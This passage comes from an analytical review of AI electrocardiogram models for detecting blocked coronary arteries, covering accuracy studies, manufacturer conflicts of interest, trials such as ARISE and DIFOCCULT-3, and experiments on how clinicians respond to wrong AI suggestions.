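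The threshold partly explains the Swedish result. The model ran there at a specificity of 99%, and lowering the threshold to 0.05 would have raised sensitivity to 64%. The choice of ECG also matters. Lindow's team used only the first ECG, whereas Herman's kept the highest reading from all of a patient's ECGs before the angiogram. The Houston investigators chose the tracing that had most influenced the decision to call the team, and a tracing that persuaded a physician is likely to be easier for a model too.

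The Porto result is harder to explain. The cardiologists did no better than the model there, so many of the tracings may have shown little sign of a blockage. The definition of OMI may also have been broad. Lindow and colleagues expect about half of all heart attacks to be occlusions, but in Porto the share was 84%. A hospital could have such a high share because it mainly receives patients for emergency treatment, or because it counts arteries that had already reopened.

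Cardiologists grade flow through an artery on the TIMI scale, from 0 (none) to 3 (normal). An artery can be blocked during the ECG but reopen before the angiogram. If researchers count only grades 0 and 1 as an occlusion, they will score the model's correct flag for that artery as a false positive. If they also count arteries with good flow, they will include some that reopened before the ECG. The tracing may have returned to normal by then, so they will score a reasonable negative result as a miss. Sharkey and colleagues found that the model's sensitivity was 96.3% for arteries at grades 0 and 1 and 86.9% for those at grade 3.

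The same flags can look more or less accurate depending on how a blocked artery is defined. In the 2023 tests, only 48.5% of flags were correct under the narrow definition, which covered flow grades 0 and 1. Under the main definition, which also included arteries with better flow that doctors had urgently reopened, 78% were correct. A weakness of the main definition is that a doctor's decision to operate urgently may depend partly on how alarming the ECG looked.

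Studies with ties to the manufacturer do not always report good results. Lindow and colleagues disclose that Smith and Meyers own shares in Powerful Medical and that Robert Herman is a shareholder and its chief medical officer. All three co-authored the 2023 paper, the Midwest study and the Swedish study, which has the lowest sensitivity in the table. Herman also led the three-centre US registry study, though the ACC's press release describes him only as a hospital researcher. The Houston study lists no company affiliations for its authors, but the company ran the model for them without seeing the outcomes. In the German study, the physician who decided which patients had a blockage is identified only as "H.P.M.", which are Meyers's initials, and did not see the model's predictions.

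### Models from other groups

Al-Zaiti and colleagues used machine learning, but trained their model on ECG measurements instead of the raw signal. Software from Philips, the equipment manufacturer, first measured each ECG, and the team selected 73 measurements, such as the height of the ST segment and the shape of the T wave. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learned which combinations of measurements indicated OMI. The team built the model with ambulance ECGs from 4,026 patients in Pittsburgh and tested it on 3,287 in North Carolina, leaving out patients whom ambulance crews had already recognised as having a STEMI. Its AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for practising clinicians and 0.75 for a commercial rule-based program. The work is mostly independent of Powerful Medical, though Smith is a co-author. Another author works for Philips.

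The paper reports a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 98% for the model, but its other figures imply that no single threshold achieves both. The model sorts patients into low, intermediate and high risk. Counting the intermediate- and high-risk groups as positive gives the 86% sensitivity, with a specificity of about 73%. Counting only the high-risk group gives the 98% specificity, but sensitivity falls to about 43%. The clinicians had a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 93%. The model still has a higher AUC than the clinicians, but its advantage is much smaller than the reported sensitivity and specificity suggest.

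In *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization*, Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a network on raw signals from a database of 540,372 Swedish emergency ECGs. The cardiologist doing the angiogram provided the label, and can usually tell a fresh blockage from an old one by how easily a guidewire passes through it. Labelling did not require a troponin result or an expert reading of the ECG.

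The network had an AUC of at least 0.95 in Swedish patients, but only 0.83 in a Brazilian hospital. In the Swedish patients, it detected 87% of occlusions at a threshold that gave false alarms for 5% of other patients. However, only 0.3% of the ECGs in the database came from patients with occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), and at that prevalence about one alarm in 20 would be correct. Gustafsson and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone deploys such models, because human readers have limited ability to oversee OMI detection on the ECG.

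*Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* draws on the same 24,511 patients as Lindow's study but uses a third model. At equal specificity, this model found 62% of occlusions in patients it had not trained on, compared with 27% for the STEMI criteria. It was built separately from Queen of Hearts, and each network found roughly twice as many occlusions as the criteria in the same hospitals, so the gain in Sweden does not depend on Queen of Hearts alone. Only 5.4% of the patients with OMI had an angiogram within 90 minutes of arriving, which left plenty of delay to reduce.

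### Should OMI replace STEMI?

Some physicians want to replace the STEMI category itself, not just add a better ECG reader. In *From ST-Segment Elevation MI to Occlusion MI*, McLaren, Nunes de Alencar and colleagues (2024) argue that the present system names a disease after one sign on one test. When a blocked artery doesn't produce that sign, the patient gets a diagnosis of NSTEMI. McLaren and colleagues want to classify heart attacks by whether the artery is blocked, using all the evidence to decide.

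Sorting patients into STEMI and NSTEMI can also hide the treatment delays it causes. *Door-to-Balloon Time Outperforms ST-Segment Elevation* reports that the speed of treatment predicted a final diagnosis of STEMI better than ST elevation did. If patients who are treated late tend to be discharged with a diagnosis of NSTEMI, a hospital's STEMI treatment times will look short even if it misses many blockages, because those patients aren't counted. In the Swedish study, 206 of the 467 patients with OMI had a final diagnosis of NSTEMI.

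One argument for keeping STEMI is its simplicity, since any physician can measure a millimetre of ST elevation at the bedside. Even *Reevaluating STEMI*, which favours the change, credits the category with helping emergency teams decide quickly and improving survival. Doctors can confirm OMI only afterwards, from the angiogram and the peak troponin level, and Mashiah and colleagues point out that it has no internationally agreed definition. A hospital that acted on suspected OMI would also call its team for more patients, and some of those calls would be false alarms.

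Supporters disagree about the definition too. In *Reply*, McLaren, Nunes de Alencar and colleagues (2025) define OMI as a complete or nearly complete blockage with so little supply from other vessels that heart muscle will soon die unless blood flow returns. They were answering one critic who wanted categories for how severe and how recent the obstruction is, and others who would ask only whether the patient needs immediate treatment. The new official definition of a heart attack has primary, secondary and procedure-related classes, based on cause, but no class for OMI (Nedungadi, 2026, *Top Things to Know*).

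The central disagreement is whether patients with OMI but no ST elevation would do better with immediate treatment. They have larger heart attacks and die more often than other NSTEMI patients, but that could be partly because a blocked artery does more damage however soon doctors open it. Mashiah and colleagues review randomised trials of earlier angiography in NSTEMI and related conditions, which found no clear reduction in deaths. Those trials did not select patients with a blocked artery, so including many patients without one could have hidden a benefit to those who had one. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* describes DIFOCCULT-3, a randomised trial in Turkey designed to test the OMI approach with help from Queen of Hearts.

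Mashiah and colleagues would use OMI alongside the existing categories for now, which fits the evidence better than replacing them. The studies give good reason to take a suspected occlusion seriously when the ST criteria are negative, but much less reason to call off the team when the criteria are positive and the model disagrees, since most of the occlusions the model missed in the Midwest had an ECG that justified calling the team.

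## What changes when an occlusion alert reaches the emergency team

Several people can start or stop an emergency catheterization, and a model's output can affect each of their decisions. Trials have tested whether alerts speed up treatment. As of early December 2026, researchers still did not know whether alerts for blockages without ST elevation also save lives.

### From the first ECG to the catheterization laboratory

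Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* that guidelines call for an ECG within ten minutes of arrival when a patient may be having a heart attack. The emergency physician reads it, and a model can add its output within seconds. The physician can then call the catheterization team, repeat the ECG, wait for a troponin result or phone a cardiologist. A positive output may lead the physician to make a call they would not otherwise have made, and a negative one may keep them from calling.

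Hospitals differ in who makes the final decision. At the Houston hospital that Cooper and colleagues studied, emergency physicians can call the team on their own authority, even if the ECG does not meet the STEMI criteria, and the cardiologist can cancel. Cardiologists there cancelled only 5 of 304 activations, and one of those five was a real occlusion. Cardiologists elsewhere have cancelled up to 60%, according to the same paper. Some hospitals avoid this conflict by leaving the decision to the cardiologist, but the extra step can delay treatment. Where both physicians have a say and disagree, they could use the model's output as a third opinion.

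A needless activation exposes the patient to an invasive procedure and often to drugs that increase bleeding. It also occupies a team that another patient may need. When an occlusion is missed, heart muscle dies from the inner layer of the heart wall outwards, as *The Irreversible March of Time* explains. In the German chest pain study, which Powerful Medical summarises, patients with an occlusion but no ST elevation waited a median of 3 hours 33 minutes from ECG to treatment, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for those with ST elevation. The patients who waited longer did not die in hospital more often (8.1% compared with 10%), but the study included only 104 occlusions, too few to show whether the delay increased deaths. Delays were much longer in Powerful Medical's *Single Center Retrospective Validation of an Artificial Intelligence ECG Model* (2024), where patients whose occlusion the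 model detected but cardiologists missed were treated about 22 hours late.

Even if physicians acted on every alert, some delays would remain. The European Society of Cardiology describes a Norwegian model that, when tested on stored ECGs, flagged only 47% of the patients who had waited more than two hours for treatment. The patients it missed tended to have smaller heart attacks, judging by their troponin levels, so the model may have found many of those who would have benefited most from faster treatment.

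### If everyone had followed the model

Researchers can estimate an alert's effect by running a model on old ECGs and assuming that physicians would have followed its suggestions. Powerful Medical's *Independent retrospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-guided pathway for rapid identification* (2026) describes such a study at UC Davis Medical Center in California. It covered 495 patients for whom an emergency physician had called the team, 260 of whom had an occlusion. The researchers compared the patients' actual care with a hypothetical pathway that included Queen of Hearts.

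In reality, 347 of the patients had an emergency angiogram. The published percentages imply that staff had stopped the process for the other 148 and were wrong about only five. The hypothetical pathway would have deferred another 43 angiograms, of which 36 were unnecessary and seven were for real occlusions. Staff had already ruled out many of the easier cases, so these figures don't show that the model is less accurate than staff. The pathway would have been faster than ordinary care, correctly ruling out 73.2% of patients without an occlusion within ten minutes, compared with 37.0%. It would also have identified 67 occlusions earlier and three later, with a median gain of 16 minutes across these 70 patients.

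In its summary, the company calls the study independent and says the investigators had no financial interest in the model's developer. The study's author list includes Robert Herman, the company's co-founder and chief medical officer.

Powerful Medical's *Can an AI ECG algorithm improve diagnostic accuracy for acute coronary occlusion* (2026) covers cases in which the hospital called off the emergency team. Of 1,224 activations at three centres, 185 were cancelled because the ECG reportedly did not meet the STEMI criteria. Seventeen of these patients had an occlusion, and the model flagged 16 of them. With a specificity of 73.2%, it must also have flagged about 45 of the other 168 patients. Only about one in four of its flags was therefore correct, but just one of the roughly 124 patients it did not flag had an occlusion.

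When the researchers reapplied the STEMI criteria, eight of the 17 missed occlusions met them. The published specificity implies that about 57 of the other cancelled ECGs did too. Physicians had therefore disagreed about a sign they could measure with a ruler. A cardiologist's opinion may not settle such disputes reliably. Patel summarises a survey in which 53 emergency physicians and 42 cardiologists decided whether to call the team for 18 difficult ECGs. The physicians were right about 66% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the model.

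The table shows what would have happened if everyone had followed the model in the two retrospective studies.

| Use of the model | Needless emergency angiograms | Patients with an occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| UC Davis: defer the angiogram if the pathway finds no occlusion | 36 fewer | 7 treated later |
| Cancelled activations: call the team back if the output is positive | about 45 more | 16 treated sooner |

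Deferring the UC Davis angiograms makes sense only if delaying treatment of an occlusion is less than about five times as bad as a needless emergency angiogram. Calling the team back after a cancellation makes sense if the delay is more than about three times as bad. A hospital that considers it ten times as bad should therefore use the model to question cancellations but not to cancel. This comparison leaves out the time that the UC Davis pathway would have saved for other patients. The study of cancellations included only 17 occlusions and probably missed others, because it counted only those shown on an angiogram, and some patients may never have had one after the team was cancelled. Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers, who helped develop the model, co-wrote that study.

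Both calculations assume that physicians always follow the model, but a physician might call the team for a pale, sweating patient with crushing chest pain despite a negative output. Suppose physicians at UC Davis had overruled five of the seven wrong deferrals and ten of the 36 correct ones. They would have avoided 26 needless angiograms and delayed only two patients with an occlusion, a better balance of benefit and harm than following the model every time. Overruling half of the deferrals at random would have halved both the benefit and the harm. The 16-minute gain also disappears if the physician waits for a second ECG before acting on a positive output.

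Like the other studies of activations, these two can't show what alerts would do for patients for whom nobody called the team.

### Faster treatment for ST elevation

The ARISE trial in Taiwan measured the effect of sending physicians real alerts. The American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023) reports that researchers randomised 43,994 emergency and hospital patients to AI-ECG or usual care. The model was used to detect STEMI, which a physician can check on the tracing, so the trial mainly tested whether physicians notice and act on a visible sign sooner when they receive an alert.

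In the results the investigators presented at a conference, the time from ECG to the catheterization laboratory was 43.3 minutes with the system and 52.3 without it (p = 0.003). Heart function and length of stay were similar in the two groups. According to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, the primary outcome in the later publication was door-to-balloon time (from a patient's arrival to the reopening of the artery), and its median was 82 minutes with alerts and 96 without. The registration on trials.co lists the time from ECG to angiography as the primary outcome and door-to-balloon time as a secondary one.

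Results were better with alerts on both measures, so the change of outcome doesn't reverse the finding. But door-to-balloon time includes the wait before the ECG, which an alert can't shorten, so part of the 14-minute difference may have come from something else. The estimate is also based on only 77 patients with alerts and 68 without, all at one hospital. According to the review, the researchers also did not analyse all patients in their assigned groups, which may have biased the result in favour of the alerts.

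The reported odds of death from heart disease were 27% lower in the alert group (p = 0.029). More consistent treatment times, which the review suggests contributed, can't explain much of the difference. If the groups were about the same size, an odds ratio of 0.73 with that p-value implies roughly 200 deaths, with about 30 fewer in the alert group. The timing analysis included fewer than 200 patients, so the mortality figure must cover a much larger group. Treating 77 people a quarter of an hour sooner could hardly have prevented 30 deaths. Physicians may have changed other care because of the system, or the difference may be partly due to chance or to how the researchers analysed the data.

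The time an alert can save depends on how quickly the hospital already responds. *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Alarm Strategy Facilitates Management of Acute Myocardial Infarction* compared patients treated before and after one emergency department introduced alerts based on symptoms, the ECG and troponin. The median time from ECG to activation fell from six minutes to four. Even a perfect alert could have saved only six minutes at that step.

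Alerts may help more when the patient's symptoms don't suggest a heart attack. Choi's team compared days when an emergency department in Busan, South Korea, displayed a model's output with days when it did not. Mean door-to-balloon time was 40.0 minutes on days with the display and 47.3 minutes on the others. Among patients with atypical symptoms, such as stomach pain or dizziness, the mean time to treatment was 42.3 minutes with the display and 57.1 minutes without it. Among those with chest pain or breathlessness, the means were 40.1 and 43.4 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

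This pattern makes sense, but the study is weak evidence for it. The researchers alternated AI days with ordinary days instead of randomising them, and the patient groups differed. For example, women made up 63% of patients on ordinary days and 48% on AI days. The paper also gives the number of expert physicians who supplied the correct ECG readings as two in one place and five in another.

### DIFOCCULT-3

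DIFOCCULT-3, a trial at 18 centres in Turkey, tests whether patients do better when physicians look for a blocked artery instead of relying on the STEMI criteria. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Time for a Diagnostic Paradigm Shift From STEMI/NSTEMI to OMI/NOMI (DIFOCCULT-3)*, each centre has one group of interventional cardiologists who follow the OMI approach and another who follow the STEMI approach. Patients are treated according to the approach of the group on duty that day.

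On OMI days, the physician who first sees a patient can photograph the ECG with a smartphone app that displays "OMI" or "Not-OMI". If the result is "OMI", the physician is supposed to promptly inform the interventional cardiologist, who makes the final decision. On STEMI days, the app shows only a message to continue usual practice.

The primary outcome is death or rehospitalisation for any reason, with one year of follow-up. The investigators give equal weight to the same comparison among patients with signs of an occlusion who do not meet the STEMI criteria. They planned for about 6,000 patients to detect a 13% relative reduction in the primary outcome.

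That result does not seem to have been published by early December 2026. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* gives October 2025 as the expected end of recruitment. If recruitment ended then, the last patients would have completed a year of follow-up only in about October 2026.

In an earlier press release, Powerful Medical (2025) said that secondary results showed treatment "up to five hours faster" and better short-term outcomes with AI assistance. Five hours is the most favourable figure, not the typical one, and the release does not specify which short-term outcomes improved. The company also calls DIFOCCULT-3 the largest randomised study of AI in cardiology, although ARISE had seven times as many patients.

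Aslanger and Aggul's 2026 abstract, *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm to remedy the failure*, gives more detail on the 4,089 of the trial's 6,007 patients who had no diagnostic ST elevation. On OMI days, physicians identified 811 of 1,274 occlusions (63.7%), with a specificity of 79.9%. On STEMI days, only 98 of 1,287 patients with an occlusion (7.6%, though the abstract prints 7.1%) were recorded as meeting the guidelines' "high-risk" criteria for faster treatment. Teams looking for occlusions found many more of them than teams using the high-risk criteria, but also raised more false alarms. These figures don't measure survival.

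The figures also suggest that the two groups differed. Of the patients without diagnostic ST elevation, 68% had an occlusion on STEMI days and 58% on OMI days. One possible reason is the enrolment rule, which admits a patient with no ST elevation and a normal troponin level if a physician suspects OMI. Physicians do not make that diagnosis on STEMI days. The OMI group may therefore include more people who never had a heart attack. They would probably do better than the rest, which could make the OMI approach look more effective than it is.

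### Why DIFOCCULT-3 cannot isolate the AI

On OMI days, physicians combine the AI reading with subtle signs of an occlusion that they have learned to recognise, bedside ultrasound, very high troponin levels and their overall impression of the patient. Most importantly, they treat a suspected occlusion immediately, even without ST elevation. On STEMI days, physicians work without the app. They can still send a patient without ST elevation for urgent catheterization as "high-risk", based on ultrasound, troponin and the patient's condition, but they recorded only 148 of 1,894 such patients as meeting the high-risk criteria.

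If fewer patients die or return to hospital in the OMI group, the app could be responsible for most of the benefit or none of it. If the groups do equally well, the app might still have found occlusions that physicians would have missed, with earlier treatment making little difference. The trial would need some OMI days with the app and some without it to measure the app's own effect. The investigators can check how often the app and the physicians agreed, but not what the physicians would have decided without seeing its output.

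The investigators compared whole approaches because someone trained to recognise an occlusion without ST elevation could not ethically ignore one just because it was a STEMI day. They therefore kept the two groups of cardiologists separate, so differences between the cardiologists could also affect the result. To estimate these differences, they plan to compare patients with obvious ST elevation, whom both groups treat the same way.

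Even if the app clearly helps the Turkish OMI teams, it might not help a hospital that only buys the app. Those teams know which subtle ECG changes to look for, so they are better able than most to confirm or overrule its output.

### A trial of the AI reading alone

A Swiss trial, NCT07077057, comes closer to isolating the AI's effect. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, it randomises individual patients with a suspected heart attack to an ECG reading with or without help from PMcardio, the platform that includes Queen of Hearts. The trial excludes patients whom physicians have already clearly diagnosed with STEMI. In the AI group, the treating clinician sees the AI output before deciding what to do. The approach is otherwise supposed to be the same in both groups.

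The trial began in August 2025 and was recruiting at one hospital in Lugano as of its last update in spring 2026. Its target is 500 participants, and primary results are due after August 2027.

The trial's primary outcome uses a "win ratio", which compares pairs of patients, one from each group. A patient who does not die of heart disease within 30 days beats one who does. If a pair ties, the comparison moves to whether an artery with little or no flow was treated within two hours, then to the time to treatment, and then to the peak troponin level. A small trial can detect a difference more easily this way than by counting deaths alone, but a "win" may mean only a lower troponin level.

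The trial may still include too few occlusions. If they are as common as in the Italian study of patients without ST elevation (7.9%), there will be about 40, or 20 in each group. The registration lists patients and outcome assessors as blinded to who received AI help, but not clinicians. If the same physicians treat both groups, they may learn from the alerts and read the other group's ECGs better, which would make the AI look less useful.

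### How often teams overrule alerts

ARISE, the Busan study and DIFOCCULT-3 do not seem to have produced a count of how often emergency teams overrule occlusion alerts. Choi and colleagues say they could not measure how many consultations, angiograms or other tests the alerts triggered. They report that the model was more sensitive than physicians but raised more false alarms (14 compared with nine among 58 ECGs without STEMI). Physicians could not see the model's output on the days these figures were collected, so the figures don't show which alerts physicians would have followed.

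In DIFOCCULT-3, the OMI teams failed to identify 463 of the 1,274 occlusions without diagnostic ST elevation. The app may have missed them, the teams may not have used it, or the cardiologist may have disagreed when it displayed "OMI". The abstract does not report how many misses had each cause, though each would call for a different remedy: a better model, easier access to the app, or better judgement about when to trust it.

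The closest available evidence comes from two studies in which people overruled other people rather than a model. Staff at UC Davis were wrong for 3% of the patients for whom they stopped the process, and physicians at the three centres in the cancellation study were wrong for at least 9%. An alert might have made them reconsider some of those decisions, but in both studies the researchers ran the model only afterwards, so nobody had to decide whether to believe it while the patient was waiting.

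## What clinicians do when a deep-learning aid is wrong

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured how clinicians respond to a neural network's wrong ECG outputs separately from its right ones. Most recent occlusion studies compare people with software instead of having them work together. For example, *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues, 2026) compared the PMcardio app with interventional cardiologists. Emergency physicians in Busan did receive a network's output, but Choi and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy on the days when physicians couldn't see it. Two ECG experiments come close to measuring the response to wrong outputs, and studies of medical images provide some of the missing evidence.

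### Two experiments with ECG readers

NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital where EchoNext's developers work, reports that 13 cardiologists completed 3,200 ECG reviews, half with the deep-learning model's output and half without. The cardiologists identified 64% of structural heart problems on their own and 69% with the output. The model alone identified 77%.

The cardiologists would have matched the model's 77% by copying every output, but their own judgement lowered their accuracy by eight percentage points. They must have overturned more right outputs than wrong ones, by about eight in every 100 cases. Overturning about 15% of outputs at random would have had the same effect, by the earlier formula for readers who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. The cardiologists may instead have been more selective and overturned more. The overall percentages don't show which happened, but they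 do suggest underreliance, as did the ignored alerts in EAGLE.

Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, controlled the errors but used no neural network. They gave 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists in Siena, Italy, 20 ECGs with diagnoses and written explanations that supposedly came from an AI system. A cardiologist had written the explanations. The diagnoses were correct in 70% of cases, and 40% of the explanations were wrong or partly irrelevant. The first five cases had no errors, so that participants would not lose trust early. One group made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the other saw the AI's diagnosis along with the tracing.

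The less experienced readers trusted such systems more after the session, while the experts' trust did not change significantly. The increase in trust may have been reasonable, because the system, though wrong three times in ten, was more accurate than the average reader. Readers who thought highly of the explanations changed their diagnoses more often, and the link was clearer for changes that corrected an error than for changes that introduced one.

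A companion paper, *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), combined the ECG experiment with one on knee scans and found that readers were more accurate when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. If the AI is better than the readers, anything that makes them follow it more will tend to raise their accuracy, even when they follow it for bad reasons. This may explain why the result runs against the common suggestion that readers commit to an opinion beforehand to prevent automation bias. Showing the AI's diagnosis first could do harm with a weaker model.

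### Wrong outputs in medical imaging

The largest imaging experiment used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, asked hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians across 13 US states saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each worked through nine written cases. According to HealthDay News (2023), two of these came without AI, to establish a baseline.

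Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%, while an ordinary model with explanations raised it by only 4.4 points. Adding explanations to the biased predictions brought accuracy to just 63.9%. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that these explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

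Wrong suggestions had a much larger effect on radiologists in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the category. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

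*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment on false alarms. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as a funnel-shaped widening of an artery, as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge). The table groups the results of both experiments by the readers' experience.

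| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Falsely marked brain scans rated clear, without AI | The same scans, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, and include no unaided readings. Part of each drop therefore comes from losing the help of a right suggestion, so wrong suggestions do less harm than the table implies. The aneurysm figures include unaided readings, but each percentage is based on just 30 readings. Experience protected readers completely in the aneurysm experiment but only partly in the mammography one. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart, which may leave even experts open to suggestion.

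A Chinese experiment on knee MRI scans found both harm and benefit from a deep-learning aid. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 scans twice, at least two weeks apart, once with a neural network's opinion on whether a ligament had torn and once without. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the network and 96.4% with it, a drop from roughly 1,020 errors to 290 per 8,000 readings.

In 132 of those 290 errors (45.5%), the clinician had been right alone but was wrong when shown a wrong AI diagnosis. The researchers attribute all 132 to automation bias. The share is high partly because the network's correct diagnoses fixed 833 readings, removing most of the other errors. Some of the 132 may also be difficult ECGs on which clinicians would have changed their answers anyway. When the network was wrong, about 64 readings changed from wrong to right, so the net loss from its wrong diagnoses was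 about 68 readings.

Orthopaedic clinicians without sports medicine training were misled most often, about 4.5 times each compared with 1.6 times for experts. Their accuracy also improved the most, from 79.0% to 95.5%, and their reading time nearly halved, from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds per scan. The experts' reading time hardly changed. The less specialised clinicians may have read faster because they searched the scan less thoroughly, though a diagnosis that is easy to confirm also takes less time than one made from scratch.

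The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. Interviews about trust, including those with EAGLE clinicians and Stockholm physicians, may therefore miss much of the overreliance that an experiment would detect.

### How far these results apply to ECGs

The imaging results apply mainly to occlusion alerts, because a physician can recheck the ECG for reasons to disagree, as the imaging readers could with the picture. A false aneurysm mark is like a false occlusion alert in a patient with thickened heart muscle. In both cases something harmless, or at least different, looks like an emergency, and a trained reader can often tell. This suggests that a physician who knows the subtle signs of occlusion would reject many false alerts, while one who has never learned them would perform more like the inexperienced readers in the table. *Automation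 bias in medicine* likewise found that wrong suggestions did more harm to the performance of less expert ECG readers.

The knee experiment probably understates the problem for occlusion alerts. Its readers answered one narrow question without the pressure of an emergency, and most were good at it unaided. The mammography task is closer in difficulty because readers must also judge a subtle pattern. But that study was designed to produce automation bias, with a run of perfect suggestions followed by a 30% error rate in the later cases, so a hospital should not expect losses of that size.

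The respiratory failure experiment also gives limited evidence about hidden conditions. Besides a chest X-ray, clinicians had symptoms and test results, the kinds of evidence a physician would use to judge a low-EF flag. They still followed many wrong predictions, so having other evidence is evidently not enough to make clinicians use it to reject the model's errors. The EchoNext experiment suggests the opposite problem, too little reliance. The difference could come from the readers, the task or how convincing the output looked.

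### Withholding unreliable outputs

The knee study proposed hiding the network's diagnosis when it was more likely to mislead than to help. When the network's score, which runs from 0 to 1, was between about 0.10 and 0.88, the diagnosis misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. Only 16 of the 200 scans fell in that range. The researchers then simulated a third round of reading by replacing each clinician's aided diagnoses of those 16 scans with their unaided ones.

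In the simulation, misled readings fell by 41.7%, from 132 to 77, while corrected readings fell only from 833 to 806. Total errors fell by 8.6%, from 290 to 265, which is a better guide to what patients would gain. Even this may be optimistic, because the researchers picked the range using the same readings they tested it on. They had already tried a milder remedy, showing clinicians the network's confidence and warning them not to rely on the network when its confidence was low, but clinicians still went wrong in those cases.

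The simulation also assumed that clinicians who know the AI has withheld its prediction decide as they would without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The patients again had respiratory failure, but this time the main results concern treatment. Each clinician first handled three cases alone. In the next six, one group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

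| | Alone | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatment but did not reduce the extra missed treatment. Many clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a "no", even though they had confirmed beforehand that it meant nothing either way. Another possible reason is that the predictions still shown drew attention to the other diagnoses. That would matter less for a product with a single flag.

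Missed treatment increased by about 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used decision-support software before and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. If experience did cause the difference, training might fix it.

The experiment tested withholding under nearly ideal conditions, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction. About 11% of the predictions they hid were correct. A real product has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) examines using a second model to identify and withhold them. It focuses particularly on predictions that are less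 accurate for some groups of patients, which could lead to unequal care if clinicians rely on them too heavily.

An ECG product could likewise withhold its output for recordings on which its model is known to perform badly, such as those showing atrial fibrillation when the model is used to detect low EF. But patients with such recordings often have diseased hearts, so if clinicians took a withheld output for a negative result, people who particularly need scans would miss them. If the product only sends a notification when it suspects disease, the two would look exactly the same, so it would have to report explicitly that it could not assess the ECG.

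Withholding a model's output also makes sense only where clinicians do better without it. On the knee scans, they were 87% accurate alone, so they could manage without the output. Cardiologists looking for structural heart disease found 64% of cases alone, so an output would have to be much worse than EchoNext's average before hiding it from them helped. For a borderline score on a hidden condition, a calibrated probability would usually help the physician more than no output.

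### Measuring decisions about a hidden condition

An experiment on occlusion alerts could follow the imaging studies by showing physicians the same ECGs with right and wrong alerts, then counting correct readings and calls to the catheterization team. For low EF, counting corrected readings would mostly measure guessing. It would also count sensible decisions as errors, because ordering a scan after a false flag can be good practice even though the physician followed a wrong output.

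*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, is a partial model for studying how clinicians respond to a wrong ECG aid. It scored what residents saw on a breast image separately from what they recommended, but it counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. If an ECG model wrongly flagged a low ejection fraction, that rule would penalise physicians for ordering a scan even when doing so was reasonable.

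A better design would start with patients who all had an echocardiogram for research, whether or not anyone suspected disease, because ordinary hospital records would leave out people no physician thought worth scanning. Clinicians would get each patient's history, earlier tests and ECG. For each case, the researchers would randomly assign each clinician to see no output, the model's real output or a notice that the output had been withheld. They could then compare decisions about the same patient across these conditions.

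Researchers could include extra cases that the model got wrong without clinicians noticing, provided nobody learned the echocardiogram results until the end. In the Brno experiment, readers could see that many suggestions were bad. Here, clinicians could not recognize the errors from the tracing, though they might sometimes suspect one when the model's flag didn't fit the patient's history.

Clinicians would then choose an immediate echocardiogram, a later one, a referral or no follow-up, and record whether they would start treatment before the scan. They would also estimate the chance of disease before and after seeing the output. In the earlier example, an EchoNext flag should raise an estimate of 20% to about 43%. A clinician who goes from 20% to 80% is relying too much on the flag, and one who goes to 22% is relying too little, whatever the echocardiogram shows. Because Cabitza's results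 suggest that committing to an opinion first changes readers' later decisions, half of the clinicians should skip the first estimate.

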